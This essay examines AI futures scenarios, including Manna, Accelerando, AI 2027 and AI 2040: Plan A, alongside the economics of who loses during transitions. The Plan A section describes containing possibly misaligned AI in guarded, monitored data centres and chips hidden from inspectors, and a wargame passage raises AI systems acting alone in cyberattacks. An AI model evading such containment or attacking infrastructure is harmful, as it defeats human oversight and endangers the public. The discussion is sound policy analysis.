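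Forecasters are less likely to overlook the possibility that AI progresses slowly if they use a grid, and less likely to forget that one event has to cause the next if they write a year-by-year story. A careful team could do both by picking two very different cells of the grid and writing a story from the present towards each, until the story reaches that cell or the team can't work out what would happen next.

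### Fiction about the years in between

Hardly anyone in AI 2027 has an ordinary job. Novelists have paid more attention to such people, though the good ones also skip things.

Marshall Brain's *Manna* (2003) begins in a fast-food restaurant where a computer program takes over the manager's work. It tells employees through a headset to walk to the bin, lift the lid and take out the bag. The restaurant runs better, so other chains buy the program. Soon the programs share records, and a worker fired by one employer can't find work anywhere. Robots eventually replace the workers too, and the narrator ends up in a bleak government dormitory.

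Forecasters usually ask when AI will be able to do a job. Brain noticed that a job can become much worse long before then, and that a manager might be easier to automate than a janitor. An official who watched only the unemployment rate would miss the period when jobs had worsened but AI could not yet do them.

But Brain gets his narrator out of the dormitory with a device similar to Bellamy's. Two visitors tell him that his father once bought him a share in a new society in Australia, where robots do the work and everybody gets an equal income. The society is already running when he arrives, and the residents explain it to him. So *Manna* describes in detail how the bad future comes about, but doesn't do the same for the good one.

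Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) follows three generations of one family through nine linked stories, from the early twenty-first century until machines have taken apart most of the inner planets. Stross adds legal conflict to the transition, with characters who fight over divorce, inheritance, tax and the ownership of companies while the technology changes around them. One teenager uses an arrangement of trusts to escape her mother's control. This focus on law seems right, because property and contracts won't disappear on the day somebody builds AGI. In Marta's story, too, a lawsuit threatens the dividend for three years.

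Stross skips ahead between stories, often by years, and fills the gaps with short bulletins on the state of the world. He also sends copies of some characters' minds to another star. By the time the copies return, a stranger economy has pushed ordinary humans to the edge of the solar system. The copies have missed the period when humans lost control, much as Julian West slept through Bellamy's revolution.

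"The Gentle Romance", by Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI at OpenAI and DeepMind, follows one man's private life through a similar amount of change. At first he leaves the AI assistant in his glasses switched off. Later he comes to rely on it, and by the end he has given up his body and joined his mind with others'. Nobody forces him, and each change seems reasonable to him when he makes it. AI 2027 also describes growing dependence on AI, but it takes only a sentence or two to say that officials who talk to Agent-5 for hours a day come to dread losing it. Ngo makes readers feel why a person might want to accept such changes, and leaves them to decide whether the man should have. Because the story stays so close to him, readers learn little about who owns the assistants or what happened to people who refused them.

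None of these writers offers probabilities, so it would be silly to grade their work as a forecast. Their work is more useful for finding questions. After reading *Manna*, for example, a forecaster could ask the measurable question of how many warehouse workers already take instructions from software.

### Why a detailed story convinces

AI 2027 is partly fiction too. According to the scenario's website, as quoted by Manuel, the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's material in an engaging style, and "the fun parts of the story are his". Far more people read it as a result. Although the rewriting didn't make superintelligence in 2027 any more likely, it probably made it seem more likely to many readers.

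In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true than detailed ones, and that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. Kokotajlo told Collier that a full story is still worth writing because an idea that sounded crazy may turn out to consist of steps that each make perfect sense, in which case the writer should take it more seriously.

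Sometimes that is real learning, but it could also be the conjunction fallacy, since each added cause makes the whole story feel more likely while making it less likely. A writer can't tell which it is by how convinced they are. One check is to write an equally detailed story with the opposite ending. If the committee's vote to slow down feels just as natural as its vote to continue, the feeling comes from the writing and shouldn't count as evidence for either. Kokotajlo challenged his critics to produce rival stories in 2021, and his team offered thousands of dollars in prizes for alternatives to AI 2027.

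Parallel scenarios have a milder form of the problem. Readers may think five futures described at similar length each have a one in five chance, even when the officials who wrote them refuse to give any odds.

Readers also remember dates. AI 2027 still has that year in its title, but Kokotajlo's own best guess had already slipped to 2028 when his team published the scenario, and by February 2026 he expected full automation of coding in 2029.

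## Counting who loses during the transition

People who lose their jobs before the dividend arrives are worse off than before, even though the end state would leave them better off. Adam Przeworski called this temporary loss the *valley of transition* and used it to explain why workers in democracies might reasonably vote against a society that would make them richer.

Przeworski (1980), in *Material Interests, Class Compromise, and the Transition to Socialism*, was writing about nationalisation. Owners who expect to lose their companies stop investing and move their money abroad, often before the election. He quotes an Italian industrialist on the eve of the 1976 vote: "we should have stayed and fought but our money is already in Switzerland". After the election, the people who take over the factories have to learn by trial and error. Incomes fall, and voters punish whichever government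 is in office when that happens. A party that won by promising higher wages therefore loses support before it can deliver them. (A dictatorship can ignore voters, though even Lenin's government had to retreat to the New Economic Policy in 1921.)

Przeworski concluded that workers would often do better to accept private profit in return for higher wages later, if they could trust the deal. That trust took decades to build in Sweden. Many workers had collective agreements by 1905, but the agreements became binding only after a Supreme Court decision in 1916, and labour courts followed in 1920.

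Marta can vote for a candidate who promises to ban AI from claims handling, even though she won't vote directly on whether insurers may use it. If enough of her neighbours vote the same way, the path to 2045 changes.

### A worked example

Suppose a worker's income is 100 a year now, falls to 60 for eight years, then rises to 150 and stays there. Compared with no change, the worker loses 40 a year for eight years and then gains 50 a year.

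Most people would rather have money now than later. A 5% *discount rate* means that 105 next year is worth the same to someone as 100 today. At that rate:

1. A payment of 1 a year for eight years is worth 6.46 today, so the losses are worth 40 × 6.46 ≈ 259.
2. A gain of 50 a year for ever would be worth 50 / 0.05 = 1,000 if it started next year. It starts eight years later, so it is worth 1,000 / 1.05^8 ≈ 677.
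3. The change is therefore worth 677 − 259 = +418 to someone who counts every later year.

A worker who retires in 15 years gets the higher income for only seven of them. The extra income from those seven years is worth about 196 today, less than the 259 the worker loses.

| Discount rate | Years counted | Losses | Gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | All later years | −259 | +677 | +418 |
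| 5% | The next 15 | −259 | +196 | −63 |
| 12% | All later years | −199 | +168 | −30 |

A minister thinking about future generations and a 50-year-old claims handler could agree on every income figure and still disagree about whether to go ahead, without either being mistaken. At a 5% discount rate, a worker needs about 18 more working years to break even. Marta, at 34, would come out ahead, but many of her older colleagues wouldn't. Workers who value income at its square root, as the cautious bloc did in the earlier example, need about 22 years, because losing 40 hurts them about as much as gaining 50 helps.

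The 12% rate might describe someone who is behind on the rent and can borrow only at high interest. At rates above about 10.7%, the change isn't worth it even to someone who counts every later year.

### What compensation would have to cover

The worker with 15 years left would need 63 today, or about 10 a year during the valley, to be no worse off overall. But the yearly payments would raise income only from 60 to 70, and rent would be due before the rest of the money arrived in year nine. To prevent any fall in income, the government would have to pay 40 a year for eight years.

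If the government borrowed the money at 5%, it would owe about 382 per worker by the end of year eight. The interest would be 19 a year, and a tax to cover it would leave workers with 131 instead of 150, still much better off than they are now. But if income never reached 150, the government would owe almost four years' income per worker and have no new income to tax.

Workers have to consider that possibility too. If the alternative is that income only returns to 100 after eight years, someone who counts every later year should accept the change only if the chance of reaching 150 is above about 38% (259 / 677). *The Political Economy of Simultaneous Transitions* (Slantchev, 2005) explains that people may doubt promises of later gains because a government can't bind itself to continue a reform until the gains arrive, or to leave people's gains alone afterwards. AI developers' promises of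 income support are even harder to rely on, since developers can't impose taxes.

Average income doesn't show who loses during the transition. If everyone earns 100 at the start and the average falls to 60, everyone could have lost 40%, or six people in ten could still earn 100 while the other four earn nothing. In the second case, most voters have lost nothing, and they may not want to pay to support those who lost their income.

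It also matters whether the whole economy shrinks or keeps growing while some people fall behind. The government can tax this year's winners to help this year's losers if the economy keeps growing, but if it shrinks, the government has to borrow or make someone else poorer.

### Britain's long wait for higher wages

Britain's economy grew faster than wages during early industrialisation. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) compares output per worker with real wages, which are wages adjusted for changes in prices.

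| Period | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

By these estimates, real wages did not grow between 1800 and 1830. Someone who started work at 15 in 1800 would have been 45 before average pay began to rise.

Allen thinks the new technology increased the demand for capital, which raised the rate of profit. Capital's share of national income rose from about 20% in the late eighteenth century to over 40% in the middle of the nineteenth. Owners invested part of their profits, and wages began to keep up with output once enough capital had accumulated. If this is right, taxing profits to help workers in 1820 might have slowed the investment that eventually raised their pay.

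In *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) disputes much of this. He says Allen's own method gives 39% rather than 46%. With newer data, he finds that output per worker was only about 16% higher in 1820 than in 1770, and real wages about 12% higher. The gap between output and wages widened after 1820 but had narrowed again by 1850.

Crafts also measures wages in two ways. Pay lagged behind output when measured by what workers could buy, because they spent much of it on food while many of their employers sold cotton cloth, which was rapidly getting cheaper. But pay had overtaken output by 1850 when measured against the prices of what Britain produced, so labour's share of national income changed little. The growing share of profits came at the expense of landowners.

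Crafts and Allen agree that workers' living standards rose slowly for decades. They disagree about whether factory owners took most of the gains or there were few gains to take. Crafts thinks even slow growth was a fairly good result, because in earlier times such fast population growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter. Other researchers estimate that real wages rose by 35% or even 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, though Crafts sees no good reason to prefer their data.

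On any of these estimates, the average worker's wages rose slowly over a long period rather than falling first and recovering later. But many handloom weavers went from earning more than 20 shillings a week at the start of the century to well under 10 by 1830, as power looms took over their trade. Most of them never benefited from the higher wages that came later.

### Poland and Russia after 1989

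Output in eastern Europe fell when its communist governments collapsed. *Winners Take All* (Hellman 1998) gives the average change in GDP across the post-communist countries for each year, the worst being −17.2% in 1992. A country that matched the average every year would have ended 1995 with about 59% of its 1989 output, or 65% if the average leaves out countries at war. The fall to 60 in the worked example is therefore plausible.

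Poland and Russia both aimed at a market economy, but Russia's losses along the way were larger and lasted longer. Poland freed most prices in January 1990. Its output fell by about 18% in two years and was back at its 1989 level by about 1996. Russia freed most prices two years later and sold many state companies quickly, often to insiders. By 1998 its output was more than 40% below its 1989 level, and it did not fully recover until about 2007, when a Russian who was 50 in 1989 would have been 68. Life expectancy for Russian men also fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994, and later rises in income could not make up for the early deaths.

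Policy explains only part of the difference. Russia had more military industry and lost much of its trade when the Soviet Union broke up, while Western governments forgave about half of what Poland owed them. Poland also did more to protect people from the downturn. It let many workers retire early, and its spending on pensions roughly doubled as a share of national income.

Przeworski later applied his argument to reforms like these and expected the people they hurt to vote against them, but those voters did not generally stop the reforms. Polish voters replaced the reformers in 1993 with a party descended from the communists, and the new government still continued most of the reforms. Across 25 countries, Slantchev found that when unemployment was high, democracies did as well as other governments at bringing down inflation and consistently better at long-term growth.

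Hellman thought the bigger danger came from people who had already gained. Half-finished reforms made some bankers, factory managers and local officials rich, and they used their influence to block further reform. Slantchev couldn't measure that influence directly, so his results are stronger evidence against Przeworski's fear than for Hellman's alternative. A writer should still take both seriously. In Marta's story, the AI companies are the early winners and fight the levy in court, while the unemployed mostly want it to go through.

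### What the job figures show by late 2026

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), updated in August, uses its data to follow a fixed group of firms with 3.5 to 5 million employees up to June 2026. The study found no sign of widespread job loss. Employment at these firms had grown by about 6% since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by about 4% in the 20% of occupations most exposed to AI.

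Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 / 110 ≈ 0.81). The same gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

This gap arose because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Employment fell most in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mainly use it to help them do the work themselves.

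Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. When the first version of their study came out, economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). The updated study compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, and finds a gap of about 18 percentage points for young workers. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes that figure, but adjusting for the share of workers who went to college cuts it to about 9 points. Adjusting for both, and for remote work, leaves a gap of 8 points that is no longer statistically significant. Graduates may be struggling for some reason other than AI, or AI may be especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn at college.

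The two groups of occupations had begun to diverge at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The sample also has too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole country. National surveys show the same pattern, but more weakly.

Several other studies find little effect. Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than when computers and the internet spread. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of workers to official records and found almost no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours up to 2024. These results don't necessarily conflict with the payroll study, since workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of its sample and a large change among them hardly affects the total. But SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, reports that other researchers have found effects similar to the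 payroll study's on the hiring of young workers in the US and the UK.

These figures all describe the past, whereas Amodei's warning about half of entry-level white-collar jobs is a forecast, and the 11.9% unemployment in Anthropic's most extreme scenario is a model's output based on assumptions about AI. Extending the payroll trend would also be a forecast. If the gap for young workers kept growing by 4 points every 11 months, it would reach about 34% by the end of 2029, but the data don't establish that it will.

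Marta's dismissal is still a forecast. In 2028 she is an experienced worker of 34, and such workers had not fallen behind up to mid-2026. But a 23-year-old whom the insurer never hired has already lost out. She generally can't claim unemployment benefits because she hasn't worked long enough, and wage insurance won't help because she has no earlier wage to insure. The Department of Labor might link emergency payments to employment among people aged 25 to 54, but these would start too late for her because that measure excludes people her age.

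### What a path must state

Anyone who proposes a path should state which groups lose, how much and in which years, and who pays before the gains arrive. Here is how that might look for Marta's story, using invented sums that assume she earned $50,000 a year.

| Who loses | Years | How much | Who pays before the gains arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates the insurer would have hired | 2026–2033 | A first job and the experience it gives | Their parents |
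| Claims handlers such as Marta | 2028–2033 | About $240,000 each, after unemployment benefits | Themselves, by selling their homes |
| Children in the county's schools | 2030–2034 | A fifth of their teachers | Nobody, unless the state steps in |
| Patients such as Marta's mother | 2034–2039 | Years of life | Nobody can |

The last column shows that Marta's story has a dividend but no plan for the years before it. If Congress borrowed money in 2028 to pay two million dismissed workers $40,000 a year until 2033, the payments would cost $400 billion. If the levy were meant to repay the loan, lenders would want the same fallback tax that the dividend needs.

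Marta's mother dies while the injections wait for a trial. Money would not help her, and the only remedy is to test the injections sooner. To do that, the regulator would have to hire and train more reviewers before 2034, while public money is also going to everyone else.

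## Testing a complete path, with AI 2040: Plan A as the example

A path can state its dates, costs and losers and still depend on somebody behaving much better than people usually do. The fullest published path to test for this is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026). In it, Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues describe how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

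AI 2040: Plan A recommends policies that its team doesn't expect governments to adopt. It also predicts what would happen if governments did adopt them, and readers can test that part as a forecast.

### From a deal in 2029 to a handover in 2040

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, summarizes the scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the late 2020s, several alarming advances in AI convince the US government that it has lost control of events. Officials fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead, so the president proposes that the two countries regulate AI jointly. China accepts, partly because it has similar worries and partly because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie. The scenario makes America wise "by narrative fiat", but other countries follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them.

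The deal has to work even if both sides try to break it. Inspectors watch the few factories that make AI chips. The two governments also trace existing chips through sales records and move them to declared data centres, which the other side can audit. The team estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready, so engineers would need to start by 2027 or 2028. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo estimated that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1% of the cost of each new data centre.

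The team assumes that China hides the other 1.5% of its chips and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The team calculates that this project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. The deal therefore can't last forever. Treaties also lapse, as the nuclear treaty New START did in 2026, and better algorithms might eventually let someone train a dangerous model on a university's computers.

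From the early 2030s, the two countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities, and in the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts. AI companies have to publish their research, so dozens of them catch up with the leaders. Nobody knows yet whether the AI systems have the right goals, so safety depends mainly on containing them. They run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them.

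The table combines dates from Astral Codex Ten, Rodriguez and Cox, and a Japanese summary, ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*.

| Year | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The US and China agree to pause new models, but people can keep using existing ones |
| 2030 | Most other countries have joined |
| 2033 | Americans start to receive a citizen's dividend of $25,000 a year each |
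| 2035 | AI does about 85% of work, and the dividend passes $1 million |
| 2036–2037 | Only 8% of Americans have jobs |
| 2040 | Governments hand some powers to AI, and superintelligence follows |

The dividend in Plan A starts in the same year as the one in Marta's story, so if her insurer still dismisses her in 2028, she waits five years for it in both. After that, she is much luckier under Plan A than in her own story.

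The size of the dividend is hard to check. Astral Codex Ten has it reaching $1.6 million in 2035, 64 times the $25,000 paid in 2033, while ITmedia gives a figure of around $1 million. For the dividend to rise 64-fold, its share of output would have to grow 16-fold, because the countries limit growth to one doubling a year and output could only quadruple in that time. The share could therefore be at most about 6% in 2033. Payments of $25,000 to some 340 million Americans come to $8.5 trillion, so the 2033 economy would have to be worth at least $136 trillion, more than four times its size today. This is conceivable in a scenario where GDP grows by about 85% in one year. The team also adjusts its dollars for extreme deflation, which might explain part of the rise.

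Rapid growth causes several of the scenario's problems. If the American and Chinese economies started out equal, and America's grew by 150% a year while China's grew by 100%, America's would be about nine times as large after ten years, and America could easily crush its rival. Someone might also turn medical technology into a weapon. The governments respond by confining AI-driven growth to special zones that everyone can monitor. Kokotajlo expects people to have more than they need but to find life bewildering, as new ideologies and political factions replace the old ones. The scenario has few lasting setbacks after the deal, and Alexander calls its middle years a "pleasant fantasy".

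Around 2040, if researchers are very certain that they have solved *alignment*, the problem of giving AI the right goals, governments give AI systems the final say over nuclear weapons and other means of seizing power. Presidents still make ordinary policy, but an AI can refuse to help with a coup. Superintelligence arrives soon afterwards, though Alexander says the timing is only meant to keep the story moving. He thinks people should wait until 2100 if the AI systems need that long to be sure superintelligence is safe.

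### How well it answers the six questions

Plan A goes further than the company essays in answering the six questions about the intervening years.

| Question | The scenario's answer | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| What has to come first? | Monitoring technology, a deal, then a gradual rise in AI capabilities | A president has to restrain the country that is winning |
| Who holds power? | National regulators who can check on each other, and many competing companies | Washington and Beijing set the ceiling for everyone else |
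| Who loses, and for how long? | Most workers lose their jobs but receive the dividend | People dismissed before 2033 need another income |
| What is irreversible? | Countries can destroy new data centres if the deal fails | Nobody can unpublish research, and the handover of 2040 would be very hard to undo |
| What would change the course? | If alignment remains unsolved, the pause continues | People may disagree about what counts as "very certain" |
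| What if a step fails? | Rivals destroy the newest computers and return to roughly where they started | Someone has to give that order in a crisis |

In 2022, Kokotajlo objected to hopeful stories that rely on luck, and his objection applies to parts of his own scenario, AI 2040: Plan A. He allowed stories to depend on difficult actions, and an American president acting wisely counts as one, but the scenario also depends on facts that nobody can choose. Dangerous AI has to keep requiring huge data centres, and AI at the level of human experts has to be able to solve alignment within a few years.

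The team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. Together, these estimates imply a roughly 4 to 17% chance that the world follows such a plan and avoids total catastrophe. Kokotajlo compares the plan to "playing Russian roulette with everyone" but thinks every alternative is worse.

### Would any president do this?

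Semafor's *View* says that the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. When Semafor asked whether a more optimistic message about AI and prosperity might be a better sales pitch, Kokotajlo said his goal was careful analysis, not persuasion, and he hoped savvier people would craft a more inspiring plan. That is a reasonable aim for a document, but someone still has to make a persuasive case for the plan because it needs a president's signature.

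Kokotajlo also compares the deal with the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly while Soviet spies were stealing secrets from the Manhattan Project. This shows that rivals can work together without much trust. But Germany had already invaded the Soviet Union, so Soviet leaders didn't need convincing that the danger was real. By the time an AI disaster made the danger that obvious, it might be too late for a deal to help.

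A reader of the newsletter version of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* asks why an alarmed American government wouldn't just take over the AI companies. It could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry in the name of national defence, and many voters would be delighted. In the scenario, presidential candidates propose more and more dramatic ideas about AI, and the reader thinks the simplest idea would win. The objection is serious because a takeover would remove the competing companies that the plan relies on to keep power spread out.

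In the interview, Kokotajlo said he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese developers largely build on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow them too. This plan would be easier to start because only one government would have to act at first, though American companies would certainly complain that China was catching up.

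### Cheating, collapse and control

Inspectors can't track new ideas the way they can count chips. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's forum post about the plan, one critic expected researchers to find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted governments to restrict what AI researchers could tell each other. Someone replying from the team's side pointed out that the plan already includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress, and warned that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant asked what would stop Washington and Beijing from secretly running such an algorithm themselves if only they had it. Secrecy would make cheating harder for everyone else, but it wouldn't make the two governments trust each other.

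The plan could also make a later race worse. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the world would keep building computers during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, the race to superintelligence would be much faster than if there had never been a deal. Whether this is a good reason to reject the plan depends on how dangerous the race would be without a deal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of extinction is 5% if the deal holds and 50% if it collapses. Someone who thinks the risk is 40% without a deal should accept one unless its chance of collapse is above about 78%. If they think the risk is 10%, that threshold drops to about 11%.

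AI 2040: Plan A's answer is *mutually assured compute destruction*. Countries place or design large new data centres so that rivals can disable or destroy them if the deal breaks down, leaving everyone with roughly the computing power they had before. This would reduce the danger if it worked. But a government might hesitate to destroy machines that paid for every citizen's income, and a rival that expected this hesitation might risk breaking the deal.

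By 2036 or 2037, the dividend would also give governments great power over their citizens. With only 8% of Americans in work, hardly anyone could strike or live on their own earnings if Congress cut the payments. Plan A's main protections against tyranny are the large number of companies and the public research, which should let people see what values a company is putting into its AI. They would help against a secretive company, but less against an elected government that openly favoured its supporters.

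### Too slow or too fast

Readers of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, slowing it down would delay useful inventions for no reason. Alexander's post argues that the slow path is still faster than most optimists expect, with cures for cancer by 2035, although in Marta's story her mother dies of cancer in 2037. But if the sceptics are right about AI, they would get the restrictions without the rapid growth, and Alexander accepts that he would then be "wrong about everything".

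For people who do expect superintelligence in 2030, delaying it could mean an enormous number of preventable deaths. About 62 million people die each year. If superintelligence would have ended all death immediately, a ten-year delay would lead to about 620 million deaths, or about 7.5% of everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 7.5 percentage points. The real threshold is lower because no technology would save everyone on its first day.

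Others want to wait much longer. The team sketches four alternatives, which Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* summarises as sabotage, a shorter slowdown, a race and a shutdown. When critics on the forum argued for the shutdown, the reply was that it was a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A". Another participant suggested restricting chip supply and letting algorithms improve slowly, which might gain 15 to 30 years. The case for the team's shorter schedule rests largely on the expectation that the deal will eventually collapse.

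### The Foresight Institute's two routes

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies, published *AI Pathways* in 2025. It contains two scenarios that run to 2035, both meant to show how the world could get the benefits of AI without a race to superintelligence.

In one, people build *tool AI*, which can be extremely good at work such as designing drugs but doesn't pursue goals of its own. This would avoid many of Plan A's problems with containment. However, by late 2026 companies were already making money by selling agents that work without supervision. A writer who starts this route today has to explain who makes companies limit products their customers like.

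The other follows *d/acc*, the name Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave to speeding up defensive and decentralised technologies. Better software security and earlier detection of new diseases are typical examples. Cities, companies and volunteers can start on these without waiting for the US and Chinese governments, and hospitals would benefit from better security in almost any future. But defence has to stay ahead of attack, and a local project can't do much if one developer suddenly gains a commanding lead.

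Plan A could use both. Secure software would help to protect its data centres, and tools that can't act alone would need less guarding.

### Writing out what happens next

In the AI Futures Project's test, called *scenario scrutiny*, someone tries to write a detailed and plausible story in which a policy succeeds, and looks for the point where the story stops being believable. The team thinks most AI policies would do badly. The test is good at exposing slogans that nobody has turned into instructions, and plans in which opponents ignore their own interests.

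Kokotajlo's list of smaller measures provides an example. One is a rule that AI companies must use at least 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research. Suppose Congress passes it in 2027, and a company that has been using 60% for research has to comply:

1. The company registers its own research staff as customers, so Congress has to define a customer.
2. It moves some research to a foreign subsidiary, so the rule has to cover computers abroad.
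3. Inspectors visit and find that they can't tell from the outside what the chips are doing. They need monitoring technology that will take another year or two.
4. The company doubles its total computing power every year. After about 19 months, 20% of the new total is as much as 60% of the old one, and its research is back to its original scale.

The rule might still be worth having, but the story shows that engineers should start work on the monitoring technology before Congress votes and that the 20% limit has to fall as companies grow, neither of which is obvious from the rule itself.

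In *Plan A*, a post on further research, Larsen (2026) argues that other proposals stay abstract so that they can fit many possible futures, and that this can hide difficulties and contradictions. He would like people to write competing scenarios, including for plans that might be better than his. Competing scenarios would help because a single success story shows only that its writer could imagine one. The writer also decides what every opponent does, and may make one of them, such as a Chinese minister, unusually reasonable without noticing.

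### Letting other people play the opponents

In a role-play exercise, opponents can make their own plans. The AI Futures Project used such exercises when it prepared Plan A, but other organisations have run them for longer.

In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and AI companies. Each round, they choose which technologies to research and what other actions to take, publicly or secretly, and facilitators decide the results. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two colleagues described the lessons of 43 games over four years in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Races repeatedly made the situation less stable. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the direction of a whole game.

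RAND's *Infinite Potential* series concentrates on a single emergency. Participants play senior American national security officials who have to advise the president just after it begins. In the *Robot Insurgency* scenario, cyberattacks hit American infrastructure, and officials don't know whether a foreign government, terrorists or AI systems acting alone are behind them. Players' preferred responses depend heavily on who they think is responsible. Plan A is vulnerable to similar uncertainty, because an unexplained burst of activity in a data centre could be a fault, a company breaking the rules or a government's first move to leave the deal.

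If an agreement collapses in a game because nobody can verify a claim, designers of a real agreement should take that risk seriously. But the number of games in which it collapses doesn't show how likely a real collapse is. The facilitators choose the starting position and the rules, and a few generous rulings can save a treaty. The players are volunteers who don't have to live with the consequences or answer to voters or shareholders. The games also share many designers and assumptions, so 43 of them are much less informative than 43 independent histories would be.

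Even if the games were independent, the estimates would be imprecise. Something that never happened in 43 games could still have a chance of nearly 7% in each game, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. That figure would apply only to the game, and the chance in the real world might be far higher or lower.

A useful exercise for Plan A would drop the assumption that America makes only good decisions. The player acting as president would have to win an election and get the deal past a Senate leader who wants it to fail. Others would play a chip maker losing its best customers, a Chinese security official hiding the last 1.5%, and a governor whose state has run out of money for people who lost their jobs in 2028. If the deal kept failing before 2029, the team would know to rewrite that part of the story first.
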